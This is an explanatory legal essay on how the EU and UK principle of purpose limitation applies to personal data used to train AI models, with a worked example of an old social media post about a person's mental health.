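# Purpose limitation and AI training data

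## Purpose limitation and how training uses data

Purpose limitation is a principle of data protection law. An organisation that collects information about people must state what it wants the information for, and may not later use it in a way that conflicts with that purpose. For instance, a clinic that collects phone numbers to confirm appointments may not sell them to an insurer looking for customers.

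AI developers train models on huge quantities of text, images and other data. Most of this data was produced for other reasons, and much of it is about particular people. Whether purpose limitation can govern this reuse is still disputed, especially in the European Union, where the principle is most developed.

### The rule and its two halves

The EU's current purpose limitation rule is Article 5(1)(b) of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since 2018. The rule is hard to understand without a few definitions.

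Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, the "data subject". A name is enough to make someone identifiable, as are location data, an online identifier, or details of their mental, economic or social identity that point to them indirectly. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, usually a company or a public body. The European Union's definition of processing covers nearly anything one can do with data, including collection, storage, alteration, use, disclosure and erasure. Every stage of building a model therefore counts as processing as long as the data involved are personal.

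A controller also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the "legitimate interests" of the controller or a third party, where the person's own rights do not override them. Legitimate interests do not require consent, which makes this basis attractive for training on data about millions of strangers.

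Purpose limitation adds two duties, one about stating a purpose and one about reuse. Article 5(1)(b) requires that personal data be "collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and "not further processed in a ...". A controller can satisfy either duty while breaking the other.

The most detailed official reading of both is probably still *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), which interprets almost identical wording in an earlier EU directive. It came from the Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of national regulators that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced in 2018. Under the opinion, a purpose is specified if it is defined well enough to show what the processing does and does not include. It is explicit if the controller expresses it clearly rather than hiding it. It is legitimate if it respects the law in general, including non-discrimination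 rules, so having a legal basis is not enough. The Working Party added that regulators should not always take the announced purpose at face value, because what counts is the purpose the controller actually pursues.

Two other GDPR rules depend on this first duty. A controller may process only the personal data necessary for its purpose, and may keep them only as long as that purpose requires. If a company has no definite purpose, nobody can work out how much data is too much or when the company should delete them.

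The reuse duty limits data to purposes that are not incompatible with the original one. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging this, such as the link between the old purpose and the new. Consent to the new use lifts the limit, and so can a law that meets certain conditions. Reuse for scientific research, statistics or public-interest archiving counts as compatible, subject to safeguards.

Von Grafenstein (2018), in *The Principle of Purpose Limitation in Data Protection Laws*, points out that two things remain open: how precisely a controller must state its purpose, and when a later use is compatible with it. He came to the subject by giving legal advice to more than 100 startups, whose founders could not reliably predict what they would be doing the following week, let alone what they would eventually want their data for. He nonetheless concluded that the principle can help innovation if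 regulators and industry work out standards together. Developers of general-purpose models face the same difficulty as the founders on a much larger scale, because their models can do many things that nobody fixed in advance.

### Where the rule came from

The principle dates from the years when governments and large firms were moving their paper files onto computers. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a resolution on private-sector data banks in 1973. The resolution barred the holder of a file from using the data for new purposes without "appropriate authorisation". Its 1974 resolution on the public sector was more lenient and allowed a change of purpose where, for example, a law explicitly permitted it.

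The drafters worried less about any single file than about how easily files could be combined. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, pointed to "vastly expanded possibilities of storing, comparing, linking, selecting and accessing personal data" in the explanatory memorandum to its 1980 guidelines. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) noted that many decisions about people already rested on computer files, such as payroll, social security and medical records. It also said that the risk to a person generally depends more on the context in which someone uses the data than on what the data contain.

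Three instruments then fixed the wording. Under paragraph 9 of the OECD's *Guidelines governing the protection of privacy and transborder flows of personal data* (1980), the controller must specify its purposes by the time it collects the data. Later uses must fit those purposes, or others that are "not incompatible" with them and that the controller specifies at each change. Paragraph 10 allows exceptions for consent and the authority of law. The guidelines are not binding, and protecting privacy was only one of their aims. According to the OECD's *The Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2010), governments also feared that restrictions on data flows would harm the world economy. The OECD's *Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (2013) repeat both paragraphs unchanged.

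The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* (1981), usually called Convention 108, put the same idea into a treaty binding on the states that ratify it. Its drafters took the reference to purposes to mean that nobody should store data "for undefined purposes". That rules out collecting data first and finding a use for it later, as some companies have since done.

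The European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995), in force until the GDPR replaced it, added the requirement that purposes be explicit. It also applied one rule to public bodies and private companies, and gave historical, statistical and scientific reuse its favoured position. The Working Party described the principle's aim as preventing "mission creep", the gradual spread of data into uses that people might find unexpected or objectionable. It also held that the principle still applies to publicly available personal data, which matters for anything on the web.

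The European Commission's 2012 draft of the GDPR would have greatly weakened purpose limitation by letting a controller use data for an incompatible purpose if it had a new legal basis other than its own legitimate interests. The Working Party urged legislators to delete that clause and add a list of compatibility factors to the law. The list in the final Article 6(4) closely resembles the Working Party's own.

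Some critics think the 1980 rule should not have been kept in this form. *Data Protection Principles for the 21st Century*, a paper on the Oxford Internet Institute's website, describes the OECD principles as the product of "a simpler time". Organisations then collected data from individuals, stored it in a computer and made predictable decisions about those individuals. A company training an AI model usually has no decision about a particular person in mind and wants the data for patterns found across billions of items.

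### How data reach a model

It helps to separate five steps, since the controller, the purpose and even the form of the data can change between them.

A company first collects data by copying web pages in bulk (scraping), using what its own users have typed or uploaded, or obtaining files from someone else.

Next, engineers turn the raw material into a dataset. They remove menus, advertising, duplicates, spam and perhaps some obvious identifiers such as phone numbers, then mix the sources in chosen proportions. Text from a support forum, a newspaper and a family blog ends up in a single undifferentiated dataset. The dataset usually omits any purpose that the writers or original websites stated for the text, because a privacy notice is on a different page from the text it covers.

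In pretraining for a language model, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model must predict each token from those before it. The model gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the training program computes a penalty of −log *p*. If *p* was 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if it was 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. The program then shifts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this across the whole dataset. Models memorise some passages closely enough to reproduce them, especially text that recurs in the dataset, although one cannot look up a document in the finished weights as one could in an archive.

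A pretrained model continues text but does not yet behave like a product. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on smaller, more selective datasets, such as example answers written by people, ratings of the model's own replies, or records from one field such as law or medicine. Fine-tuning often has a much narrower purpose than pretraining, and its data can be more intimate, since real conversations with users are useful for teaching a model to converse.

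In the last step, deployment, users type new personal data into the product, and the company may keep that data to train its next model. It may also reuse the old dataset for that training. If the company publishes the weights, other developers can fine-tune them for purposes it never considered.

Lawyers disagree about how many purposes this chain contains. PANELFIT's *Purpose limitation*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, advises developers to treat training, validation and deployment as steps with distinct purposes, a view it takes from draft guidance by the UK's regulator. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR*, argue more cautiously that each stage may bring a change of purpose, and that a new technique alone does not. A shop that predicts demand with a neural network instead of a spreadsheet, for example, may still be pursuing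 the same aim. None of this binds a court, but the practical stakes are large. A developer must state a purpose and find a legal basis for each stage if the stages have separate purposes, whereas one sentence in a privacy notice might cover every stage if they all share a single purpose called "developing AI".

### Three sources of data

The rule also works differently depending on where the data came from.

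First-party data are what a company holds from its own users. The two duties apply most straightforwardly here, because the same controller stated the original purpose and now wants to depart from it. Funta and Kohlenz give the example of a shop that takes customers' addresses to deliver parcels and later trains a recommendation system on them. Because training is a new purpose, the shop must show that it is compatible with the original one. Funta and Kohlenz also observe that sellers rarely collect customer data with model training as the declared aim.

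With scraped pages, the developer has no relationship with the people in the data and usually no way to contact them. Purpose limitation still applies when a page is public, but it is less clear which purpose the new use must be compatible with. One view treats scraping as a new collection, so the developer states its own purpose and there is little to compare it with. The other view is that the developer is reusing data the website collected, so the website's purpose still matters. The UK has amended its version of the law, the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), to cover data collected "whether from the data subject or otherwise", which favours the first view. The EU text does not include these words.

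Other datasets were first collected for a separate project, and medical research is the standard example. Patients may have agreed to let a hospital use their scans in a study of one disease. A developer who later wants the scans for a commercial diagnostic model cannot rely on the GDPR's favourable treatment of research just because the scans came from a study, since that treatment covers only reuse for research.

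A text can belong to more than one of these groups. For example, a post is first-party data for the social network that hosts it and scraped data for anyone else who copies it.

### A post from 2014

Suppose that in 2014 a woman writes on a social network that her brother has been depressed since the winter, has stopped going to work and will not see a doctor. She posts under her own name, so her friends know whom she means. Her brother has no account. Years later her post is in a dataset for training a language model, either because the network is building the model or because another company scraped the page.

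The post is personal data about the sister. It is also personal data about her brother, because anyone who knows her can tell who he is, even though it does not name him. European law has long protected people in his position. The drafters of Convention 108 wrote that a person has rights over information about himself "even where this is gathered by others".

It is also health data, a category that expressly includes mental health. Article 9 GDPR prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, and the 1995 directive, which was the law when she posted, had a similar prohibition. Both make an exception for data "manifestly made public by the data subject", but the data subject is the brother, who made nothing public.

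The sister may well be outside the GDPR, which exempts individuals acting in a "purely personal or household" capacity. That exemption does not cover the network or the AI developer. Her reasons for posting don't settle what either of them may do, because the relevant purpose is the controller's. In 2014 the network's purposes might have been hosting posts and selling advertising. The directive required a controller that obtained data about a person from someone else to tell that person its purposes, unless this was impossible or took disproportionate effort. But even a diligent network would not have mentioned model training, because it had no such plan, so nobody told the sister or the brother about it.

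Purpose limitation, or a rule that depends on it, could affect what happens to the post at these points:

1. when the developer states its purpose, if "training a model" is too vague to count as one;
2. when the developer turns an old post to a new use, if the two purposes are incompatible;
3. when the post leaves the setting in which the sister shared it, if the norms of that setting forbid the move;
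4. when the developer claims a legitimate interest in training;
5. when legislators decide whether to exempt AI training from the limit;
6. when the developer relies on consent, and again when the data pass to another company;
7. when the sister or the brother objects;
8. when a regulator or court finds, after training, that the use was unlawful;
9. when someone puts the finished model to a purpose of its own.

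## Stating a purpose for a model that can do many things

A developer has to state why it wants the sister's post before copying it into a dataset. Under the Working Party's 2013 opinion, a stated purpose "should leave no doubt or difficulty in understanding", according to Mondaq's *New data protection guidance welcomed*, a summary for lawyers. Hogan Lovells's *Article 29 Working Party gives new guidance* lists four phrases that the Working Party thought would usually be too vague without more detail: "improving user experience", "marketing purposes", "IT security purposes" and "future research". Someone who reads "future research" in a privacy notice can't tell whether the company plans to study delivery times or its customers' health.

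France's supervisory authority, the CNIL, has since explained how the rule applies to AI training datasets. It expects the developer to define the purpose at the start of the project, which is not hard when the developer knows what the finished system will do. In one of the CNIL's examples, an organisation collects photos of trains with passengers on board to train an algorithm that measures how crowded trains are at stations. The CNIL accepts that if the finished system has a precise purpose, the purpose of the training is precise too.

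The developer of a general-purpose model gathers the training data before anyone knows how the model will be used. The CNIL imagines an organisation that trains an image classifier on pictures of people, vehicles and food, then publishes it for anyone to adapt. One company might use it to count passengers on a platform and another to find defects in products. The organisation planned neither use when it collected the pictures and may never learn of them.

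### The CNIL's two criteria

The CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), a summary of its recommendations, says the rule must be "adapted to the context of AI, without, however, disappearing". It rejects the conclusion of some developers that the rule cannot apply to models that can do many things, because training can produce abilities that nobody anticipated.

Its adaptation is to ask what the model is and what it can do, instead of what people will use it for. A developer of a general-purpose system must state both of these:

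- the type of system, such as a large language model, a computer vision system or a generator of images, in terms that the people in the data can understand;
- its technically feasible functions and capabilities, meaning those that the developer can reasonably foresee while building it.

Because the word used is "foresee", the original statement presumably still stands if a model turns out to have an ability that its developer could not reasonably have predicted.

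The CNIL gives three examples of statements that pass:

- developing a large language model that can answer questions, write emails, reports and computer code, translate, summarise and correct text, classify it and analyse the feelings in it;
- developing a voice recognition model that can identify a speaker and the speaker's language, age and gender;
- developing a computer vision model that can detect vehicles, pedestrians, street furniture, road signs and traffic lights.

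It also gives three example purposes that fail. "Development of a generative AI model" leaves out the capabilities. "Development and improvement of an AI system" leaves out both the capabilities and the type. "Development of a model to identify a person's age" includes a capability but leaves out the type.

The last of these fails even though a model that only estimates age is much narrower than the voice model that passes. A reader cannot tell from it whether the developer wants recordings of voices, photographs of faces or samples of writing. Stating the type of model shows people what kind of data the developer is after, which is probably what they most need to know. The CNIL is therefore testing how completely a developer describes its system, and a complete description can still be very wide. All three of its accepted statements contain an "etc.", which leaves the list open.

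The CNIL recommends further detail as good practice. A developer could name the foreseeable capabilities that carry the most risk, such as those that would make a system "high risk" under the EU's AI Act. It could give the conditions of use, such as whether it will sell the model or publish it openly. It could also state what it has excluded by design. For example, a language model might handle only short texts, or an object detector might be too slow to work in real time. These additions are voluntary, so a developer can satisfy the CNIL by listing everything its model can do, without stating the model's limits.

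Scientific researchers may start with a less precise objective and refine it as the project proceeds, since nobody can fully describe a discovery beforehand. The CNIL limits who can claim this flexibility. It may presume that a university's or publicly funded project is research, whereas a private company should in principle meet all five of its tests: novelty, creativity, uncertainty about the outcome, a systematic method, and results that others can reproduce or transfer. A company that trains a commercial model and keeps its methods secret would struggle to meet the test of reproducible or transferable results.

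### The UK's separation of model and application

In its February 2024 consultation, *Generative AI second call for evidence*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) took the view that developing a generative model and developing an application on top of it are different purposes, whether or not anyone fine-tunes the model. It counted gathering scraped data into a repository as a further purpose. The ICO reasoned that one model can support separate tools for brainstorming, answering customers' emails and drafting contracts, and that a different organisation may control each tool. If a developer treats these purposes as one, it cannot show which data each of them needs.

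For the train photos, France's CNIL sees a single objective covering both training and use, while the ICO would presumably see two. The practical difference is smaller than this suggests, because the CNIL also requires a separate check of legal basis, data and retention at each stage.

The ICO wants a purpose to be detailed enough for the developer, the people in the training data, the people whose data the finished product handles, and the ICO itself to understand. A developer that relies on "processing data for the purpose of developing a generative AI model" is likely to have trouble explaining what the phrase covers, why it needs particular kinds of personal data, and how it passes the balancing test for legitimate interests. The ICO accepts that a purpose is harder to specify early in development than later, but it still expects a developer to consider which functions the model will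 have and what types of deployment could result.

Like the Working Party, the ICO holds that a purpose is not legitimate if it breaches other laws, and it names copyright and contract law. The ICO does not decide copyright disputes, so applying this condition depends on other bodies.

Of the 16 people and organisations who answered the ICO's survey on this chapter, 12 agreed with its analysis. Another 30 organisations wrote in separately, and the largest group of respondents overall came from the creative industries, so the figure is weak evidence of what AI developers thought. In December 2024 the ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) kept the same position. Respondents of all kinds had asked for examples of a sufficiently specific purpose for training. The ICO said it would consider this for the next version of its guidance, so British developers at that point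 had a standard without the worked examples that the CNIL offers.

### Three candidate statements

Suppose the social network that hosts the sister's post now wants to train a chatbot's language model on its users' posts. Its lawyers draft three versions of the purpose. The question here is only how the purpose is worded, not whether the network may reuse posts from 2014 at all.

"To improve our services" would fail under both regulators. It is close to "improving user experience", which the Working Party found too vague. It doesn't mention AI, so it is less informative than "development and improvement of an AI system", which the CNIL rejects. The ICO would ask whether the sister could understand from it why and how the network uses her post. She couldn't, and might reasonably think the network was fixing its search box.

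The purpose "to develop AI" discloses that something new is happening, but the CNIL would still reject it because it specifies neither the type of AI nor its capabilities. It is also broader than "developing a generative AI model", a phrase the ICO criticised. The ICO said developers would have difficulty justifying that phrase rather than rejecting it outright, but it is hard to see how they could justify a broader one.

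"To develop a large language model able to answer questions and summarise text" would probably meet the CNIL's criteria, since it names a type of model and two capabilities, like a shortened version of the CNIL's own accepted example. But if the network's engineers also expect the model to write code, translate and classify messages by mood, those capabilities are reasonably foreseeable and the statement has to include them. Leaving them out would make the statement less compliant, even though the narrower wording sounds more protective.

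Under the ICO's approach, the third statement is better than the other two but might not be enough. It describes functions, as the ICO wants, but it omits the likely deployments and does not indicate why the network needs personal posts in particular. It also covers only the model, so the network would need a second statement to build a customer service assistant or a companion app with it. That statement should be much easier to write because by then the network would know what it is building.

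### Whether "train a model" is a purpose at all

AI developers and some law firms told the ICO that it is hard to state an explicit purpose during development because downstream uses are open-ended. Financial firms that use other companies' models worried that if developers fix the purposes during training, customers may lose the freedom to find new ones. Technology trade bodies said that development and deployment run in a cycle, for example when a model keeps learning from its users, so a rigid line between them could stifle innovation. They also feared that stating a detailed purpose would reveal to competitors what a company was about to release.

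The law firm Cripps, in its *Foreword and summary* to a reply to the ICO, called purpose limitation "extremely important" but concluded that the "old (twentieth century) way" of applying it cannot work for generative AI. Cripps argued that because a generative model responds to unpredictable inputs, it is very hard to be specific about how the model will use personal data.

These arguments are most persuasive as a point about who controls what. A developer chooses the type of model and can test its capabilities, so it can describe both honestly. Its customers choose the uses, and a customer that processes personal data has its own duty to state a purpose. If the law also required the developer to list the uses, the list would be either too long for anyone to read or made up of guesses. On this view, the CNIL's criteria cover everything a developer can truthfully state, and the ICO's split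 between model and application assigns the rest of the duty to whoever can perform it.

In a press release on its opinion, the Article 29 Working Party (2013), a group of European regulators, wrote that purpose limitation has to reconcile predictability with "the pragmatic need for flexibility". Supporters of flexibility can also cite this, but the passage is about finding further uses for data that an organisation already holds, so it gives little support to a vague purpose at the outset. If anything, it counts against one, because nobody can judge whether a later use fits an original purpose that could mean anything.

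Many civil society and creative industry respondents told the ICO that "developing a model" is too broad a purpose unless the developer also makes the model's uses clearer, and some thought that no developer could define an adequate purpose when it trains a model. If the latter are right, training a general-purpose model on personal data breaches Article 5(1)(b) however carefully the developer words its notice. Neither the ICO nor the CNIL has gone that far. Funta and Kohlenz raise a milder doubt. They note that technical writers treat machine learning as a neutral method, while the GDPR requires a purpose that lets people foresee the nature and extent of the processing, so they question whether a reference to model training can be enough by itself.

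The other complaint is that a purpose as broad as "a language model" excludes almost nothing, and it seems to me harder to answer.

 

A stated purpose is supposed to limit the data an organisation uses, as it does in the train example. The organisation needs pictures of carriages, not of the station café, and it could blur the faces because it is measuring crowds. The CNIL asks developers of language models to choose in the same way, by working out in advance which personal data are useful and collecting only those. But pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word of any text, and a model meant to answer questions on every subject can learn something from nearly every page. The sister's account of her brother's depression is useful in this sense, as is a recipe or a court report. The statement of purpose that the CNIL accepts for a language model gives an engineer no reason to leave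 the sister's post out.

### What such a statement still rules out

A CNIL-style purpose does constrain the developer somewhat. It prevents a company from training a model without saying so, under a general phrase about improving services. It also limits the dataset to one kind of system. A developer that collected posts for a language model could not use them to build a searchable file on named people, or sell them to an insurer, without stating a new purpose and justifying the change. Even a second language model is not automatically covered, because the ICO expects a developer that reuses a dataset for a new model to check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

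The statement does much less to limit what the model is used for later. The wording that the CNIL accepts for a language model includes classifying text and analysing feelings, so a tool that sorts people's messages for signs of depression would use abilities that the developer had properly declared. Only the purpose of the company deploying the tool would restrict it. This is one reason some scholars propose binding the trained model itself to a purpose.

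The statement also does little to keep sensitive text out of training. The CNIL suggests that developers who scrape the web exclude sites such as health forums by default, but it presents this as a safeguard for those relying on legitimate interest, not as a consequence of the purpose. A developer could get a similar result by including in its purpose a declaration that, for example, its model would not handle health information about private individuals. Engineers and regulators could then check whether the developer had kept to that declaration. The CNIL's advice on functions excluded by design is a step toward this, and it would do more good as a requirement than as a recommendation.

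Finally, a purpose is explicit only to people who come across it. The network can show its statement to the sister when she logs in, but her brother has no account. If another company scraped the page, neither of them has any reason to visit that company's website.

### Warnings that the principle would come under attack

Politicians can change the law that underlies this argument over wording. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, expected them to try. According to ITPro's *GDPR in the age of AI raises a “data dilemma” for enterprises*, he told a European Parliament committee in April 2024 that there were already "quite strong attacks on the principles themselves" and that purpose limitation in particular was likely to be "questioned". LexisNexis' *EU privacy chief warns against AI-led rollback of GDPR purpose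 limitation* (2024) reports that in the same month he predicted a review of the GDPR could come in 2025 and feared that it would "begin with the principles".

At a conference in September 2025 he gave a broader warning, that technical simplification of the GDPR might gradually turn into challenges to its foundations, according to *#PrivacyCamp25*, a summary by EDRi, the digital rights network that organised the event. In *CPDP 2026*, a speech closing another conference, Wiewiórowski (2026) accepted that legislators can improve any regulation but urged them to avoid changes "that risk undermining core foundations and principles".

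He was right that a reform would come, and AI training is central to it. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position that would open up personal data for AI training, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* for the German news site netzpolitik.org.

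## Testing whether old data may be put to a new use

Stating a clear purpose does not by itself allow the network to train on posts it already holds. It collected the sister's post in 2014 to host it and sell advertising alongside it. It can reuse the post for AI training only if the people concerned consent, a law authorises the reuse, or the training passes the compatibility test in Article 6(4) GDPR.

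### When the test applies

In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (*Digi*, 2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose readings of the GDPR bind national courts, held that everything a controller does with data after collecting them is "further processing", including copying them into a second database. But the controller has to test compatibility only if the later purpose differs from the original one.

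If the network tells its users today, in specific enough terms, that it will train a model on their posts, it does not need to run the test before training on the posts they write tomorrow. The CNIL takes a similar position: a company has to test the reuse of its own data if it did not foresee that reuse and tell people about it. The test therefore mainly protects data collected before the notice. Users who keep posting after the privacy notice changes lose its protection for their new posts, whether or not they read the notice.

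The controller runs the test itself and does not normally need a regulator's approval first. It must be able to show its reasoning later, and a supervisory authority or a court can reach a different conclusion.

### The five factors

Article 6(4) requires the controller to consider:

1. any link between the original purpose and the new one;
2. the context in which it collected the data, particularly its relationship with the people they are about;
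3. the nature of the data, particularly whether they are special category data or concern criminal offences;
4. the possible consequences of the new use for those people;
5. whether there are appropriate safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

The list is open-ended, and the GDPR does not assign weights to the factors. The best guide to weighing them is still the Article 29 Working Party's 2013 opinion, which groups the third and fourth together. The Working Party rejected a purely formal comparison of the two written purposes because it would encourage controllers to draft the first in legalistic terms that allow almost any later use. It preferred to consider what a reasonable person in the data subject's position would expect.

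The opinion explains which way each factor weighs but sets no thresholds. Reuse is harder to defend the further the new purpose is from the original one. It is also harder to defend if it would surprise people or if the controller has power over them, for example because the law required them to hand over the data or they had no other service to turn to. Sensitive data leave less room for reuse, as do consequences that are negative or even just uncertain, including the distress of losing control over one's information. Good safeguards can sometimes make up for weaknesses on other factors.

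The Working Party illustrates the range from compatible to incompatible uses with a shop that delivers weekly vegetable boxes. The shop can clearly use a customer's address for each delivery. It needs to properly assess compatibility before it emails her offers for dairy products or passes her purchase history to a butcher. Using data about customers' computers to secretly give Windows users bigger discounts than Apple users is very probably incompatible.

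One factor can outweigh several others. In another of the opinion's examples, a school gives its pupils' contact details to a charity that runs workshops on using the internet safely. The purposes are close and the children would benefit, yet the Working Party leaned towards incompatibility because the school could have told the parents about the workshops itself. A test like this gives clear answers in extreme cases, but careful people could well disagree about the cases in between, and the company that wants the data is the first to decide.

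### The link in *Digi*

Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database after a server fault in April 2018. It fixed the fault but did not delete the copy. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker", someone who breaks into systems to report their weaknesses, gained access to the data of around 322,000 people and told the company. The Hungarian authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000.

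The CJEU held that the five factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purpose and the new use, and that they keep reuse within people's legitimate expectations. It found a specific link here, since errors in the subscriber database could disrupt the service that customers had signed up for. Nothing before the Court suggested that the data were sensitive or that the copying had itself harmed anyone, though it left the Hungarian court to check this. However, keeping the copy for longer than the tests and repairs required breaches the GDPR's limit on storage, and the Court gave no weight to Digi's explanation that it had forgotten to delete it.

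This gives AI developers only limited reassurance, because the test database served the same contracts for which Digi had collected the data, and few AI projects are that close to the original purpose. A network operator that trains a fault detector on its own logs has a good analogy to Digi's case, but one that trains a chatbot to "improve its services" is relying on a much looser connection than the one the Court described.

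### What follows from passing or failing

If the new use fails the test, it is unlawful. The Working Party said that a controller cannot make it lawful by finding another legal basis, such as a new legitimate interest, or by rewriting its contract with users. The controller can leave the data out, ask for consent, or rely on a law that permits the reuse, if there is one. The Working Party's 2013 opinion treated consent as one safeguard that could help to compensate for a change of purpose, but Article 6(4) of the GDPR exempts a use based on valid consent from the test.

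Authorities disagree about whether a new use that passes the test still needs its own legal basis. Under recital 50, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, a compatible use needs no legal basis "separate from that which allowed the collection". On a literal reading, the network could train on the sister's post under whatever basis it had for hosting it. The Working Party, interpreting the older directive, treated compatibility and legal basis as two requirements, both of which a controller must always meet. The CJEU quoted recital 50 in *Digi* but also held that any processing must satisfy one of the conditions in Article 6.

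The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) offer a way to reconcile these positions, at least for research. A controller may often keep its original legal basis, but it has to check that this basis suits the new use. Public interest or legitimate interest usually does. Consent often doesn't, because it may not cover the new purpose, and neither does a legal obligation in many cases.

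The disagreement would matter, for example, if the network hosted the post under its contract with the sister. A contract justifies only the processing necessary to perform it, and showing a post to friends does not require training a chatbot. Under the EDPB's approach, the network would have to find another legal basis, most likely legitimate interest, and justify training under that basis as well. On the literal reading of the recital, it could skip this step. A cautious company would not rely on that reading, because it fits poorly with the Court's wording in *Digi*.

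### The post from 2014 in a spam filter

Suppose the network wants to train a junk-message filter on old posts. The sister's post would serve as an example of a genuine message.

The link is similar to the one in *Digi*, because spam spoils the service that users joined. People expect a network to fight spam, so the use would surprise few of them. The consequences are also modest. A filter produces a label or a score rather than text, so it is unlikely to reveal anything about the brother. Its most common mistake would be to hide a harmless post. The network could remove names before training and, unlike Digi, delete the copy afterwards.

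The difficulty is the nature of the data, since the post describes the brother's mental health. Passing the test would not give the network an exception under Article 9, and he has not consented. The Working Party also considered it relevant whether a controller could reach its goal by less harmful means. The network could, because a filter can learn what genuine messages look like from millions of posts that don't mention anyone's health. Using ordinary posts for the filter would probably pass the test, but the network should leave this post out.

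### The post from 2014 in a chatbot

The link is far weaker for a general-purpose chatbot. Users posted to talk to people they knew, while the chatbot would produce text for anyone, on any subject. Even if the network offered the chatbot inside its own app and called it part of the service, that would not make every use of old posts necessary for the service.

In 2014 the sister could not have expected this use. The network could argue with some force that everybody now knows AI companies train on posts, since the Working Party accepted that a change in society's expectations can sometimes justify a new use. But knowing that companies do something is different from finding it acceptable, and the second factor concerns the setting in which the network obtained the post. The factor therefore resembles contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow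 according to the norms of the setting it came from.

The Working Party's opinion describes a similar case. A photo-sharing site promises users that it will share their pictures only with the people they choose. Two years later it emails them a new policy that treats them as having agreed to any use of their photos, including promotion of the site, unless they remove the photos within 30 days. The Working Party found the new use incompatible and doubted that consent obtained this way could remedy that, partly because users had few alternatives. The cases are not identical, since the network may have promised less in 2014, and training does not display anyone's post in an advertisement. Still, an email with a deadline would not be enough to permit training on an old archive.

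The consequences are hard to predict, which also counts against the network. The model might memorise the passage and reproduce it, or the network might publish the weights and lose control over their use. Most users will never suffer visible harm, but the brother could if a stranger or an employer came across the story.

The network's best argument comes from the opinion's annex on big data. The Working Party distinguished organisations that look for trends and correlations from those that want to know about particular individuals. The second group would almost always need people's opt-in consent. For the first, compatibility could depend largely on "functional separation", meaning measures that prevent anyone from using the data to make decisions about the people in them. A developer can argue with some justification that pretraining is trend-finding, since the company isn't trying to learn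 about the brother or any other individual. But a language model can also reproduce what it has memorised about individuals, and its users may ask it about them. To rely on this argument, the network would have to remove names, test for memorisation and keep the results.

If the network trained on its whole archive, it would probably fail the test for the sister's post. A narrower project would be more defensible, such as one that used only posts users had made public, filtered out health information, and gave people clear notice and an easy way to object, though the notice would still not reach the brother.

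California's standard for reuse is simpler. Under the regulations that implement the California Consumer Privacy Act, a business may use personal information for purposes that consumers would reasonably expect, given factors such as their relationship with the business, the kind of information, and how clearly the business disclosed its purpose. It may also use the information for another disclosed purpose if that purpose is compatible with the context in which it collected the information. Any other use requires consent. Consumers' expectations are therefore the main standard, rather than one consideration among several as in Europe. The Californian statute also excludes most information that consumers have made public themselves, so the rule probably wouldn't cover a public post.

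### Why scraped data mostly fall outside the test

The compatibility test is a poor fit for public posts scraped by an AI company that has no connection to the people who wrote them. If scraping counts as a new collection, training is the company's original purpose, and there is no earlier purpose to compare it with. There is also no relationship between the controller and the data subject to assess, which is the test's second factor.

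Another UK amendment supports this view. Article 8A of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation*, which Parliament added in 2025, lists the same five factors but defines the original purpose as the one "for which the controller collected the data". A British scraper can therefore start from its own purpose rather than the website's.

In France, the CNIL expects different checks depending on where a dataset came from. A company that reuses its own data for a purpose it had not announced must run the full test. If it buys data that the seller gathered for another purpose, the seller must run the test before passing them on. A developer that downloads a publicly available dataset need only check that it is not manifestly unlawful, as a leaked dataset might be. The CNIL recommends four checks: that the description names the sources, that the dataset does not stem from a crime and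 has not been the subject of an official sanction, that there is no glaring doubt about its legality, and that it contains no sensitive data or has undergone further checks if it does. The developer does not have to confirm that the publisher complied with the whole GDPR.

These duties leave a gap. If the network sold its users' posts to an AI company, it would have to justify the change of purpose. If the company scraped the posts without asking, the network would have made no decision to justify, and the company would have no earlier purpose of its own to compare with the new one. Nobody would then compare the new use with the sister's reason for posting, although the effect on the brother would be the same as if the network had sold the post.

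The new-collection view can be disputed. Under the EDPB's research guidelines, if one controller gives data to another for scientific research, neither has to run the test. There would be little need to specify this for the recipient if recipients never had to run it. On the other hand, in one of the EDPB's examples, an institute gathers public social media posts to study a dialect. It checks its risks, safeguards and legitimate interest, and the EDPB does not mention the social network's purposes. This example is weak evidence for the view, because the institute's work is research and would be exempt from the test anyway.

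A scraper must still state a purpose, have a legal basis and obey the rules on special category data. It escapes only the duty to respect the reason the data first went online, which is the part of purpose limitation that would have protected the sister's expectations.

### The presumption for scientific research

Researchers can reuse old data without showing that the new purpose resembles the original one, as long as they apply the safeguards that Article 89 requires.

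Regulators now read this rule more generously. In 2013 the Working Party held that the equivalent provision was not a general authorisation and that controllers still had to consider all the usual factors when choosing safeguards. It also thought that, in principle, researchers should reuse health data only with consent. In its draft 2026 guidelines, the EDPB holds that controllers do not need to run the test. An April 2026 compromise proposal would write this position into the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). Consultation on the draft guidelines ran until 25 June (Matheson, *EDPB publishes Draft Guidelines on processing of personal data for scientific research*, 2026).

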